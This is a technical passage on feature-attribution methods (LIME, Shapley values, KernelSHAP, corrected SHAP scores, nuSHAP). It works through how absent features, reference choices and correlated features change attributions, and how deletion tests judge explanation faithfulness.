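Depending on the reference, Shapley values either scale an absent feature's credit by how common the feature is or set that credit to zero. With the all-zero reference, they match LIME for text, except that they include the absent feature with a value of zero, while LIME omits it. The zero may be more misleading than the omission, because a reader can easily take it to mean that the classifier ignores x₂, although x₂ has the largest weight of the three features.

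With the data reference, Shapley values give x₃ more than twelve times as much credit as x₂, while LIME for tables gives x₃ half as much as x₂. Both rankings describe the classifier correctly, because LIME's 0.6 is the effect of adding x₂, and the Shapley value of 0.012 is how far the absence of x₂ raises this score above the average.

Sarpong and Commey make the same argument about attribution methods in general. They cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that such disagreement is evidence about the classifier only if the methods use the same reference and fill in features the same way. By this standard, the fiftyfold gap between 0.6 and 0.012 is not evidence about Classifier 1.

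### KernelSHAP, and how much LIME's kernel matters

Computing Shapley values exactly requires v(S) for every set of features. Three features have 8 sets, but 20 have more than a million. Lundberg and Lee therefore proposed KernelSHAP, which estimates the values with a weighted linear regression much like LIME's. The inputs are vectors of zeros and ones, the targets are the predicted scores v(S), and the coefficients are the Shapley values. For a vector with k ones out of M, the weight is:

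π = (M − 1) / [ C(M, k) × k × (M − k) ]

C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of M. The weight is infinite for k = 0 and k = M, so the surrogate must match the average reference score when all features are unknown and the classifier's score when all are known. LIME has no such constraint. Its surrogate for Classifier 2 predicts 0.95 for the explained input, although the classifier outputs 1.

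In the Classifier 2 regression, the constraints fix the base value at 0.45 and the sum of the coefficients at 0.55. The two remaining vectors have equal weights. The score rises by 0.45 when only B is known and by 0.05 when only A is known. Together these increases fall 0.05 short of 0.55, and the best fit splits the shortfall evenly, which gives coefficients of 0.475 for B and 0.075 for A.

The kernels of LIME and KernelSHAP weight copies of the email very differently. For the six-word email, LIME's weights after one, three and five deletions are 0.94, 0.50 and 0.06, while KernelSHAP's are 0.167, 0.028 and 0.167. KernelSHAP gives a copy with one remaining word the same weight as a copy with one deleted word, so it does not favour copies close to the original.

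The difference in kernels has no effect for an additive score such as Classifier 1's. The predicted score v(S) is exactly 0.538 plus a fixed amount for each known feature, which is 0.2 for the first, 0.012 for the second and 0.15 for the third. A linear model therefore fits perfectly, as it does in LIME for tables, so the weights don't matter. If we swapped the two methods' kernels, x₂ would still get 0.012 from KernelSHAP and 0.6 from LIME for tables.

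A zero in the regression means different things in the two methods. In LIME for tables, a 0 for x₂ means that the copy *has* x₂. In KernelSHAP, it means that the explainer has drawn x₂ from the reference, where x₂ is absent 98% of the time. Lundberg and Lee's account of LIME, in which removing a feature is equivalent to substituting its average, does not fit LIME for tables.

The kernel matters when scores are not additive. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) derives what LIME computes when its kernel is very wide or very narrow, assuming that the regression has an intercept but no penalty and includes every set of features once.

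With a very wide kernel, all sets count equally, and LIME's coefficients become *Banzhaf values*. A Banzhaf value averages a feature's contribution equally over all sets of the other features, whereas a Shapley value averages it over the orders in which features can be added. Banzhaf values need not add up to the difference between the score and the reference score. With a very narrow kernel, LIME approaches *leave-one-out*, which removes one feature from the full input and records the change. The wide-kernel result follows from a known theorem. Lin and colleagues support the narrow-kernel result with an informal argument and numerical checks, but do not prove it.

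They also calculated that LIME's default widths bring it close to Banzhaf values for 10 to 25 features, but this seems doubtful for text. They put the default width parameter for text at σ² = 25, which would give the six-word email a weight of about 0.99 after five deletions. The formula from Mardaoui and Garreau gives a weight of 0.06, which corresponds to σ² = 0.125.

LIME for text also samples differently from what the theorem assumes, since it first draws the number of words to delete. For a rule that needs three words, each word has a Banzhaf value of 0.25 and a Shapley value of about 0.33. LIME for text gives each word about 0.30 in a long document, even with a very wide kernel. The link to Banzhaf values fits image LIME better, because a separate coin toss determines whether each superpixel is hidden.

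Classifier 2 lets us compare the effects of the kernel and the encoding. If the explainer fills in unknown features from the data, the absence of A gets 0.075 as a Shapley or Banzhaf value (the two are equal with two features) and 0.1 under leave-one-out. With LIME's encoding for tables, the coefficient is 0.5 without proximity weights and approaches 1 as the kernel narrows, so the two encodings give different values at every kernel width.

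### When features are correlated

So far, the explainer has filled in unknown features without looking at the known ones. This is *marginal* resampling. The alternative, *conditional* resampling, draws them only from cases that match what is already known:

marginal: v(S) = average of f(x_S, r) over the reference, where r supplies the features outside S

conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

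Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with the conditional formula, then assume independent features to make the computation practical. Sarpong and Commey note that KernelSHAP uses the marginal formula by default. The two formulas agree if the features are independent, but otherwise they can give an absent feature very different credit.

Suppose x₂ in Classifier 1 is a rash, and the table also has a column for fever, which the classifier ignores. Fever occurs in 4% of patients. Half of the patients with fever have a rash and nobody else does, so 2% of all patients still have a rash. The patient whose prediction is being explained has a fever but no rash.

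With conditional resampling, knowing about the fever raises the probability of a rash from 2% to 50%. If the fever becomes known first, the predicted score falls by 0.288, and learning that there is no rash then raises it by 0.3. If the absence of the rash becomes known first, the score rises by 0.012, and learning about the fever doesn't change it. The next table gives the averages over the two orders, along with the values for two marginal references.

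| Resampling and reference | Absence of the rash (x₂) | Fever |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal, all patients | 0.012 | 0 |
| Conditional, all patients | 0.156 | −0.144 |
| Marginal, only patients with fever | 0.3 | 0 |

Unlike the LIME and marginal SHAP values, the conditional Shapley value of 0.156 reflects how surprising the missing rash is in a patient with a fever. But the conditional method also gives the fever −0.144, which a reader would take for opposing evidence, although adding or removing a fever never changes this classifier's score.

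Supporters of marginal resampling object that conditional resampling may give credit to a feature the model does not use, whereas marginal resampling always gives it zero, as *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) summarises. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) adds that marginal values help with debugging. If body-mass index and weight are correlated, marginal values show which of the two the model uses, while conditional values spread the credit over both.

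The main objection to marginal resampling is that, like LIME for tables, it creates unrealistic inputs, here patients with a rash but no fever. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) uses an example with two correlated features to show that some evaluation points lie well outside the training data, where the model has to extrapolate. This is harmless for a formula like Classifier 1, but a neural network may give erratic outputs there.

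An attacker can also exploit this weakness deliberately. Sarpong and Commey describe a model that discriminates on real data but shows no bias on the unrealistic inputs that LIME and KernelSHAP create, so the explanations hide the discrimination. Lin and colleagues prove bounds that show why conditional resampling resists such attacks. Two models that agree on all realistic inputs get identical conditional attributions, even if they differ elsewhere. However, conditional resampling has a weaker guarantee against small changes in the input, because such a change can also shift the distribution from which the explainer draws the missing values.

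Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither marginal nor conditional Shapley values are the right choice in general. They tested the two on a credit risk problem and a biology problem, and a different one worked better in each. The usual rule, as given in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, is to use marginal values to explain the model and conditional values to explore relationships in the data.

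By this rule, marginal resampling is the better default for a faithful explanation. The −0.144 given to the fever column is hard to defend as a description of a classifier that doesn't use that column. Sarpong and Commey also recommend marginal values as the default for tree models, and suggest discussing conditional values where the correlation is structural, for example when one column is a function of another.

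Restricting the reference to patients with fever partly solves the problem, as the last row of the fever table shows. Marginal resampling then gives the absence of the rash 0.3 and still gives the fever 0. These values explain why this patient scores higher than other patients with fever. With this approach, someone has to decide which cases are similar, and the data has to contain enough of them.

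### What to report about the reference

A Shapley value is incomplete without its reference, just as "20 metres higher" is incomplete without a starting point. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions, and two of its items cover this. Under one, a study should report the reference input if there is only one (zeros, the mean, a blurred image), or otherwise the distribution and the number of samples drawn from it. Under the other, it should report how the method fills in unknown features, for example by marginal or conditional resampling.

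They regard dependence on the reference as a fault only when researchers leave their reference unstated or present the result as the only correct attribution. This seems right, although readers then have to do a lot of work to figure out what each reference implies for each feature.

There is also no safe default reference point. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) observes that tabular data rarely have a neutral one, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the attributions. The median is especially risky for yes-or-no columns because it is 0 for any feature that fewer than half of the rows have. It therefore hides the absence of every such feature, just as a row of zeros does.

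A faithfulness score may not show which baseline to use. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) compared a zero baseline with a mean baseline for neural networks that simulate physical systems and found no meaningful difference in faithfulness. Each baseline had its own explainer and its own correct values, so both explainers could score well while measuring contributions relative to different baselines. The paper recommends always reporting the baseline with the attribution.

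The number of reference rows matters most for rare features. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) lists the sampling of background data as one reason why repeated SHAP explanations of the same prediction differ. Suppose a user explains Classifier 1 with 100 randomly chosen rows as the background. On average, two of these rows have x₂, but in 13% of such samples none do, and the absence of x₂ gets exactly zero credit. If four rows have x₂, its absence gets 0.024, twice the correct value.

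Printing an absent feature's frequency beside it would help here, as it would for LIME, provided the frequency is computed from the background rows. For a linear classifier, a reader could then divide the Shapley value of 0.012 by the frequency of 0.02 to recover LIME's 0.6.

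## Do Shapley values over symbolic features rank them correctly?

A symbolic feature is a named, usually yes-or-no property, such as "requests internet permission". Shapley values over such features can give credit to a missing property and name it in words a reader understands, but whether they rank the properties correctly is disputed. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) argue in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* that they do not, because a feature that belongs to no minimal reason for a prediction can outrank one that does. Their examples are correct, but they show an error only if the ranking is supposed to reflect minimal reasons.

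### What symbolic features add

Suppose a malware detector's input is the list of permissions an app requests. Each permission has a name, and a 0 means the app does not request it, so an explanation can include an entry such as "does not request internet access" without further translation. Switching a permission on or off also does less damage than deleting words from a sentence or greying out part of a photograph, because the result is still a list of permissions. Some combinations may still be impossible.

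Symbolic features are often few enough to calculate Shapley values exactly, since ten yes-or-no features have only 1,024 subsets. The SHAP package's estimates can differ from these exact values. Huang and Marques-Silva compared the two using decision trees trained on six public datasets with 6 to 10 yes-or-no features. SHAP ranked the features in the same order as the exact values for 113 of 3,200 inputs, or 3.5%. For about 30% of the inputs, it put more than eight pairs of features in the wrong order (ten features form 45 pairs). A wrong ranking can therefore come from the estimate, even if the definition of Shapley values is sound.

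### What names do not guarantee

Naming the features still leaves a choice of reference, and the Shapley values depend on that choice. For the door lock (Classifier 2), the absence of A, the blocklist entry, is labelled "not on the blocklist" whichever reference is used. Its Shapley value is 0.075 with the data as the reference, 0 with a row of zeros, and 0.375 if all four combinations of A and B are equally likely.

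Naming a property also does not show that the classifier uses it. The malware detector receives the permissions directly, but an image classifier receives pixels. To explain an image classifier with named properties, someone has to extract the properties with another model and then fit a second classifier that uses them to reproduce the image classifier's predictions, so the Shapley values describe the second classifier.

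Suppose a skin-lesion classifier relies only on colourful patches, a shortcut like the one Hesse and colleagues studied, and predicts "malignant" when there is no patch. The list of properties contains only "irregular border", which half of the lesions have. If patches appear in 90% of the lesions without an irregular border and 10% of the lesions with one, the second classifier will predict "malignant" with probability 0.1 for the first group and 0.9 for the second. The average prediction is 0.5, so for a lesion without an irregular border, the absence of that property has a Shapley value of 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, although the original classifier never used borders. The extractor can also miss a property, so a 0 may mean "not detected" instead of "not there".

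These problems would complicate any comparison between LIME on raw inputs and Shapley values on symbolic features. Such a comparison changes the features, how they are removed and how their scores are summarised, so a better result for the symbolic version would not show that Shapley values were responsible. It would test how the methods treat absent features only if some predictions depended on missing properties and the researchers checked this by adding them.

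### Reasons that guarantee a prediction

The objection of Huang and Marques-Silva rests on a different kind of explanation, which lists features without scoring them. An *abductive explanation* is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. If x is the explained input, a set X of features is sufficient when:

for every input z: if zᵢ = xᵢ for all i in X, then f(z) = f(x)

An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if it loses any one of its features. A feature is *relevant* to the prediction if it occurs in at least one abductive explanation, and *irrelevant* otherwise.

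For the door lock, the only abductive explanation is "B = 1 and A = 0". Neither condition is enough by itself, so both are relevant. The explanation includes the absence of A in the same way as the presence of B. It reads as the rule that the door opens if the card is valid and not on the blocklist.

Abductive explanations also leave out absences that are not needed for the guarantee. *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a decision tree with four features and an input that lacks the first two. One abductive explanation is that the first feature is absent and the fourth is present. The other is that the third and fourth are present. The second feature's absence appears in neither, so it is irrelevant.

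### A rule with four features

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, give a small classifier that shows the conflict. With y₁ to y₄ for its yes-or-no features, it outputs 1 if at least one of these conditions holds, and 0 otherwise:

- y₁ and y₂ are present;
- y₂, y₃ and y₄ are present;
- y₁ and y₃ are present and y₄ is absent.

The explained input lacks y₁ and y₂ and has y₃ and y₄, so the output is 0. Each condition needs y₁ or y₂, so the absence of both guarantees a 0. The absence of y₂ together with the presence of y₄ also guarantees it, because the first two conditions need y₂ and y₄ rules out the third. These are the only two abductive explanations, so y₁, y₂ and y₄ are relevant and y₃ is not.

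Huang and Marques-Silva treat all 16 inputs as equally likely when they compute the Shapley values. The table gives the average output when only some of the explained input's features are known.

| Known from y₁ and y₂ | Neither y₃ nor y₄ known | y₃ known | y₄ known | Both known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 3/8 | 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/2 |
| y₁ | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| y₂ | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

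With four features, the Shapley formula gives a weight of 1/4 to the change that a feature makes when no others are known, or when all three others are. Each change with one or two others known has a weight of 1/12. For y₃ and y₄ this gives:

y₃: 1/4 × 1/8 + 1/12 × (1/8 + 1/8 + 1/8) + 1/12 × (0 + 1/4 + 0) + 1/4 × 0 = 1/12

y₄: 1/4 × 0 + 1/12 × (1/8 − 1/8 + 0) + 1/12 × (0 + 1/4 − 1/4) + 1/4 × 0 = 0

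The same calculation gives −1/8 for y₁ and −1/3 for y₂. The four values add up to −3/8, which is the output, 0, minus the average output, 3/8. Ranking the features by absolute value puts the irrelevant y₃ third and the relevant y₄ last, with a value of zero.

The ranking accounts for absence, placing the absence of y₂ first and the absence of y₁ second. The conflict concerns the two features that are present.

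Huang and Marques-Silva also prove that such classifiers exist for every number of features above two or three, depending on the type of conflict. The conflict is therefore not limited to tiny examples, but the proof does not show how often it occurs in trained models.

### Does the example show an error?

An abductive explanation shows which values are enough to fix the prediction, while a Shapley value measures how far a feature moves the average output. Huang and Marques-Silva themselves point out that once the known features guarantee the prediction, learning another one changes nothing. All the credit for y₃ therefore comes from orders in which it becomes known before the prediction is guaranteed, when its presence makes an output of 1 more likely.

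The sign of the credit also matters. In this classifier, adding y₃ to an input can change the output from 0 to 1 but never from 1 to 0. Its presence can therefore only count against a prediction of 0, so it cannot help guarantee that prediction. Huang and Marques-Silva rank features by absolute value, but a user could instead rank them by how strongly they support the predicted 0. The order would then be y₂, y₁, y₄, y₃, with the irrelevant feature last.

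y₄ gets a score of zero because two effects cancel. Adding y₄ changes the output from 0 to 1 when y₂ and y₃ are present and y₁ is absent, and from 1 to 0 when y₁ and y₃ are present and y₂ is absent. Zero is the correct average of these effects, even though the classifier uses y₄.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) considers the reply that the measures are simply different. It answers with adversarial examples, which are altered inputs that change the prediction, and proves that a feature occurs in some minimal set of such alterations exactly when it is relevant. In the example, adding y₂ changes the output, as does adding y₁ while removing y₄. Changing y₃ is never necessary. Someone who relied on the size of the Shapley values to reverse the prediction would try y₃ before y₄.

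This is a good argument against using Shapley values to look for ways to change a prediction, but it does not show that they misstate a feature's contribution relative to the average. Huang, Marques-Silva and their co-authors call a score "misleading" if it is nonzero for an irrelevant feature or zero for a relevant one, so any measure of average contribution that produces such scores is misleading by definition.

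Ranking by support does not resolve every case. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, by Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025), uses a model with two features, which can be called u and w. If u is present, the output is 1. If u is absent, the output is 1.5 with w and −0.5 without it. The explained input has both, so its output is 1, and u alone guarantees this. The average output is 0.75. It rises to 1 if only u is known and to 1.25 if only w is known, so the Shapley values are:

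u: 1/2 × (1 − 0.75) + 1/2 × (1 − 1.25) = 0

w: 1/2 × (1.25 − 0.75) + 1/2 × (1 − 1) = 0.25

The whole difference from the average goes to w, although w has no effect on any input that contains u. Here the sign of the score does not indicate this problem.

*The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) gives an even more extreme example with four features, in which both relevant features score 0 and the two irrelevant ones score −0.042 and −0.208. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) extends the result to models with continuous inputs and outputs, so the conflict does not depend on yes-or-no features.

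### Replacing the value function

At AAAI 2025, Létoffé and colleagues presented a fix that keeps Shapley's formula but changes v(S), the number assigned to a set S of known features. Their simplest version replaces the model's output with 1 if it matches the output for the explained input and 0 otherwise. For a classifier, this explains only the predicted class, so the arbitrary numbers assigned to the other classes no longer affect the scores.

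In the model with u and w, the average is now 1/2. Knowing u raises it to 1 and knowing w leaves it at 1/2, so u gets a Shapley value of 1/2 and w gets 0, which removes the conflict. The four-feature rule already has only two outputs, so this version only reverses the signs of its Shapley values, and the irrelevant y₃ still has a larger absolute Shapley value than y₄.

Létoffé and colleagues tested this version on six small decision trees with more than two classes. They counted a mismatch whenever an irrelevant feature had a larger absolute score than a relevant one. The SHAP package produced 43 mismatches on 112 inputs, and the modified version produced none. The trees came from earlier work on the flaws of SHAP, so these results don't estimate how often mismatches occur in practice. According to the paper, a broader test is unrealistic at present because researchers can compute exact scores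 only for very simple models.

A stronger version uses sufficiency directly:

v(S) = 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction, and 0 otherwise

The resulting *corrected SHAP score* of a feature is the share of possible orders in which it completes a sufficient set when features are added one at a time. In the four-feature rule, a sufficient set needs y₂ and either y₁ or y₄. Of the 24 orders, y₂ completes the set in 16, y₁ in four, y₄ in four and y₃ in none.

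| Feature | In the explained input? | Relevant? | Shapley value | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | no | yes | −1/8 | 1/6 |
| y₂ | no | yes | −1/3 | 2/3 |
| y₃ | yes | no | 1/12 | 0 |
| y₄ | yes | yes | 0 | 1/6 |

The corrected scores are still Shapley values, but of a different game. Létoffé and colleagues prove that a corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

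They also argue that choosing a single reference input does not solve the problem. The explainer never varies a feature that has the same value in the reference and the explained input, just as it never varies absent features when the reference is a row of zeros. Only a reference that differs from the input in every feature avoids this, and even then a relevant feature can get a score of zero. Suppose the output is 1 whenever u is present, and when u is absent, it is 2 with w and 0 without w. If the input has both features and the reference has neither, u scores 0 and w scores 1.

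### What corrected scores do with absent features

The table compares the scores for the two example classifiers. A corrected score requires a definition of "the same prediction", so for Classifier 1 the corrected score explains a label that is positive when the classifier's output is at least 0.4. The absence of x₂ then guarantees the label when combined with either the presence of x₁ or the absence of x₃.

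| Method | x₁ (present) | x₂ (absent) | x₃ (absent) | B (present) | A (absent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, data as reference | 0.2 | 0.012 | 0.15 | 0.475 | 0.075 |
| Shapley, all inputs equally likely | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Corrected score | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Most of the change in the ranking comes from the reference. Treating all inputs as equally likely is enough to put the absence of x₂ first and to make the absence of A equal to the presence of B. Like LIME's coefficients for tabular data, the corrected scores also ignore how rare a feature is. They do so because a single possible counterexample, however improbable, invalidates a guarantee.

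As a result, they have the same difficulty with wide tables. In the hospital example, each of the 500 diagnoses lowers a linear score by 0.1. Suppose a patient has five of them and would keep a positive label with at most three more. To guarantee that label, an explanation has to fix the absence of 492 of the other 495 diagnoses. It would not include any of the five present ones, because their presence can only make a positive label less likely. Each of the 495 absent diagnoses therefore gets a corrected score of about 0.002, and the five present ones get 0. Ordinary Shapley values with the data as the reference, by contrast, rank those five highest by absolute value.

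Létoffé and colleagues prove that corrected scores can never be negative, so these scores cannot show what counts against a prediction.

Numerical outputs also require a choice of how large a change counts as a different prediction. The 2025 paper sets this tolerance at 0.5 for the model with u and w and treats a difference of exactly 0.5 as no change. By this rule, an output of 1.5 matches the explained output of 1, so the presence of w also guarantees the prediction, and u and w should each score 1/2. The paper nevertheless treats w as irrelevant. The 2026 paper requires the outputs to be equal, which makes w irrelevant as intended. A small change in the tolerance can therefore move a feature's score from 0 to 1/2, so reports of these scores should always state the tolerance.

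### The cost, and an approximation called nuSHAP

Fast algorithms exist for computing ordinary Shapley values on d-DNNFs, a class of logical circuits, but Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing the corrected scores is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist. This is because a corrected score of zero shows that a feature is irrelevant, and deciding whether a feature is irrelevant is already hard for these circuits. The corrected scores are easy to compute from a complete table of inputs and outputs, but the table doubles in size with each additional yes-or-no feature.

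The difficulty of computing even a single abductive explanation also depends on the type of model. According to Marques-Silva's summary of progress up to 2022, efficient algorithms exist for decision trees and naive Bayes classifiers. The problem is hard in theory but manageable in practice for random forests and boosted trees. For neural networks, it was hard in practice too.

In January 2025, Marques-Silva and colleagues proposed nuSHAP, a tool that estimates the corrected scores. It samples orderings of the features instead of going through all of them. For complex models, it also checks sufficiency only on a sample of inputs, such as the training data. A set of features then counts as sufficient if no row in the sample contradicts it, which is much weaker than a guarantee over all possible inputs.

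In 2026, Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP with SHAP, using the same samples for both. They explained 50 inputs from each of ten tabular datasets and 20 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. They measured how closely the two feature rankings agreed with rank-biased overlap, which runs from 0 to 1. They applied it to the top five features, with most of the weight on the top three. The next table gives some of the averages. Where it shows two values, they come from ranking the SHAP scores with and without their signs.

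| Dataset | Model | Overlap of the rankings | SHAP, seconds | nuSHAP, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iris | decision tree | 0.84 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| mux6 | decision tree | 0.69–0.70 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| adult | logistic regression | 0.31–0.37 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| conn4 | nearest neighbours | 0.19–0.21 | 21.7 | 4.5 |
| dna | boosted trees | 0.17–0.43 | 23.0 | 4.5 |
| MNIST | convolutional network | 0.0 | 281.3 | 48.9 |

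The two tools' rankings largely agree for iris and mux6, so Létoffé and colleagues go too far in concluding that there is essentially no correlation between them. The rankings do disagree on the larger datasets, but this does not show which is more faithful, because the tools estimate different quantities. The comparison also does not separate the features that an input has from those it lacks. The running times show that nuSHAP is practical, at least when it checks sufficiency on a sample.

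That sample can be misleading when the feature whose absence matters is rare. Suppose only 0.1% of cards are on the blocklist and half of all cards are valid. In about 61% of random samples of 1,000 cards, no card is both valid and on the blocklist. Every valid card in such a sample opens the door, so validity appears sufficient, and the absence of A gets a score of 0. Adding a single valid card on the blocklist would raise that score to 0.5. Someone who already suspects that the blocklist matters can add such a card, but no one can tell from the score of 0 that it is missing.

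## Are explanations that rely on negative evidence less faithful?

The available evidence doesn't show that explanations relying on negative evidence are less faithful. The most common check, the deletion test, often sets features to zero, which changes nothing if the feature is already absent. An explanation that cites an absent feature then scores badly even if it is correct. Other versions of the test do take absent features into account, but how much those features affect the score depends on how the test changes the input. Negative weights can also mislead a reader even when they describe the classifier accurately.

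### How often explanations name absent features

In *Can We Trust Your Explanations?*, Fan, Wei and colleagues (2020) explained the predictions of Android malware classifiers using 295 yes-or-no features, most of which record whether an app calls a particular system function. Two of their five explanation methods, Anchor and LORE, produce rules that specify a value for each feature they include. For one malicious app, Anchor's rule has seven conditions, five of which require a feature to be absent, and LORE's rule has four, two of which require an absence. Across the nine rules printed in the paper, at least 24 of the 37 conditions are absences.

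The paper uses these rules to illustrate unstable or conflicting explanations, so they are not a representative sample. An app also probably lacks most of the 295 features. If so, even randomly chosen conditions would include many absences. No broader count was found for Android apps, diagnosis codes or object attributes, though one may exist.

The other three methods, LIME, SHAP and LEMNA (which fits a mixture of linear models), list feature names and weights without saying whether the app has each feature. This can make explanations seem to conflict. For the same app, LIME gave the permission to read text messages a weight of +0.011 and SHAP gave it −0.085, which Fan and colleagues present as a contradiction. But some versions of LIME report the effect of having a feature, while SHAP reports the contribution of the app's own value for that feature. If the app lacks the permission, both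 signs could be right, because having the permission would make an app look more malicious and lacking it would make this one look less so. This is a guess, since the paper doesn't list the app's features.

For a linear classifier, we can calculate how much of a feature's total attribution comes from inputs that lack it. Suppose a feature has weight w and is present in a share q of the data. With the data as the reference, its Shapley value has size |w|(1 − q) when the feature is present and |w|q when it is absent. Averaged over the data, presence and absence each contribute |w|q(1 − q), so half of the feature's total SHAP attribution comes from inputs that lack it, however rare the feature is. LIME for tables gives the feature a coefficient of size |w| in every input, so the share from absences is 1 − q, which is 98% for x₂ in Classifier 1.

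### The same rankings under three tests

Classifier 1 computes 0.5 + 0.4 x₁ − 0.6 x₂ − 0.3 x₃, and only x₁ is present in the input being explained. LIME for tables ranks the absence of x₂ first and x₁ second. SHAP, using the data as the reference, ranks x₁ first and the absence of x₃ second. The table shows how far the score of 0.9 falls when a deletion test changes the top one or two features in each ranking.

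| How the test changes a feature | LIME's first (x₂) | SHAP's first (x₁) | LIME's first two (x₂, x₁) | SHAP's first two (x₁, x₃) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets it to 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Switches it to the other value | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Draws it from the data (average) | 0.012 | 0.2 | 0.212 | 0.35 |

LIME appears wrong about its top feature when the test sets features to 0. The result would be the same if the classifier's weight for x₂ were −6 instead of −0.6, because the test never switches x₂ on. LIME scores higher than SHAP when the test switches feature values, and SHAP scores higher when the test draws replacement values from the data. Setting features to 0 suits methods that assign no attribution to absent features, such as LIME for text or SHAP with an all-zero reference. Each test tends to favour the method that removes features in the same way.

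The scoring formula can also change which explanation is rated more faithful. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Rahnama, 2023) describes a deletion score that replaces features with a baseline, such as their average, and divides the change in the prediction by the change in the input. Replacing x₂ with its average of 0.02 lowers the prediction by 0.012, so its deletion score is 0.012 / 0.02 = 0.6. The deletion score for x₁ is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. The division therefore puts LIME's top feature, x₂, ahead of SHAP's top feature, x₁, even though replacing x₁ changes the prediction more.

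Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* that a test can be biased if it replaces features with something other than the explanation's own baseline. Using the same baseline is a sensible way to check whether a method computed what it was meant to, but it can't show which of two methods with different baselines is more faithful. If both the explanation and the test use zeros, neither will measure the effect of a feature's absence.

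Fan and colleagues used a test closer to switching. They changed the values of the top features and checked whether the predicted label changed. Their only worked example turns a 1 into a 0, but they presumably also turned 0s into 1s, since many of the rules consist mainly of absences. LIME ranked first for both detecting malware and sorting it into families. On one dataset, changing its top five features changed the label of 71% of the malware samples. SHAP ranked fourth of five for detection and second for families. These rankings fit the pattern in the table, but the paper doesn't report how many of the changed features were absent, so LIME may have ranked first for other reasons.

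### Four security systems

*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) compared six explanation methods on four neural networks, all small by current standards. Drebin+ detects Android malware from thousands of features, such as permissions and network addresses. Mimicus+ detects malicious PDF files from 135 features. DAMD examines the instructions in an Android app, and VulDeePecker looks for security flaws in source code.

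For each system, they removed the highest-ranked features and recorded the remaining score for the originally predicted class. To remove features, they set them to 0 in Drebin+ and Mimicus+, replaced instructions in DAMD with one that does nothing, and replaced code tokens in VulDeePecker with vectors of zeros. The table gives the area under the resulting curve. A smaller area is better because it means the score fell faster.

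| System | Integrated Gradients | Gradients | Layer-wise relevance propagation | LIME | LEMNA | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | 0.446 | 0.472 | 0.474 | 0.580 | 0.656 | 0.891 |
| Mimicus+ | 0.206 | 0.213 | 0.213 | 0.257 | 0.405 | 0.565 |
| DAMD | 0.499 | 0.858 | 0.504 | 0.919 | 0.983 | 0.966 |
| VulDeePecker | 0.574 | 0.856 | 0.625 | 0.571 | 0.764 | 0.869 |

Gradients measure how steeply the score changes with each feature. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the score back through the network layer by layer. Warnecke and colleagues recommend layer-wise relevance propagation and Integrated Gradients overall.

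Sampling noise is at least as likely as absent features to explain SHAP's poor result on Drebin+, where its ten top features overlapped by only 31% on average between runs. Zeroing absent features would have had no effect, which could have hurt SHAP's score, but this is an inference because the paper doesn't report how many of the top features were absent. Several details also count against it. The paper describes both LIME and SHAP as setting random entries to 0, and if so, neither could have assigned importance to an absent feature. Plain gradients can rank an absent feature highly, yet they did almost as well as Integrated Gradients. SHAP also did worst on VulDeePecker, whose input is a sequence of code tokens with no entries for missing ones.

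An absence is a more plausible cause of another of the paper's findings. For one benign Android app, SHAP gave every feature a weight of exactly zero. Warnecke and colleagues explain that SHAP works only if some altered copies of the app receive the opposite label. A few features are enough to make an app look malicious, but many make it look benign, so removing some of the benign ones rarely changes the label, and the regression has no difference in labels to fit. Only 31% of the benign apps had at least 5% of their copies classified as malware, a share that was sometimes enough for a usable explanation.

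The network may have classified the app as benign because it lacked suspicious features. Setting features to 0 can never add a suspicious one, so the explanation would be empty, like LIME's explanation of the rule "A is absent". For the same app, the gradient method highlighted a touchscreen, an entry in the app launcher and internet access, but malicious apps often have these too. The paper did not test this possibility, but someone could add the permission to send text messages to the app's feature list and check whether the malware score rises.

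The PDF data may contain an absence of the same kind. The feature that counts fonts occurs in 98.4% of benign files and 20.8% of malicious ones, so files without it are about 50 times as common among malicious files as among benign ones. Files with JavaScript, the best-known warning sign, are only about 15 times as common. The features that Integrated Gradients ranked highest for malicious files include JavaScript but not the missing fonts. With a baseline of zeros, which the paper gives as its example, the method could not have given the missing fonts any attribution, and the zeroing test would not have revealed the omission. It is unknown whether the network uses the missing fonts.

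### Averages and random draws

Two studies from 2026 replace features with averages or random values, which lets a feature's absence affect the result. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (Balfaqih and Arief, 2026) trained six models to predict whether medical supplies would travel by air or by land and sea. Of the 47 features, 43 are yes-or-no indicators for 38 destination countries and five product groups. Each shipment has one country and one product group, so 41 of its 43 indicators are "no".

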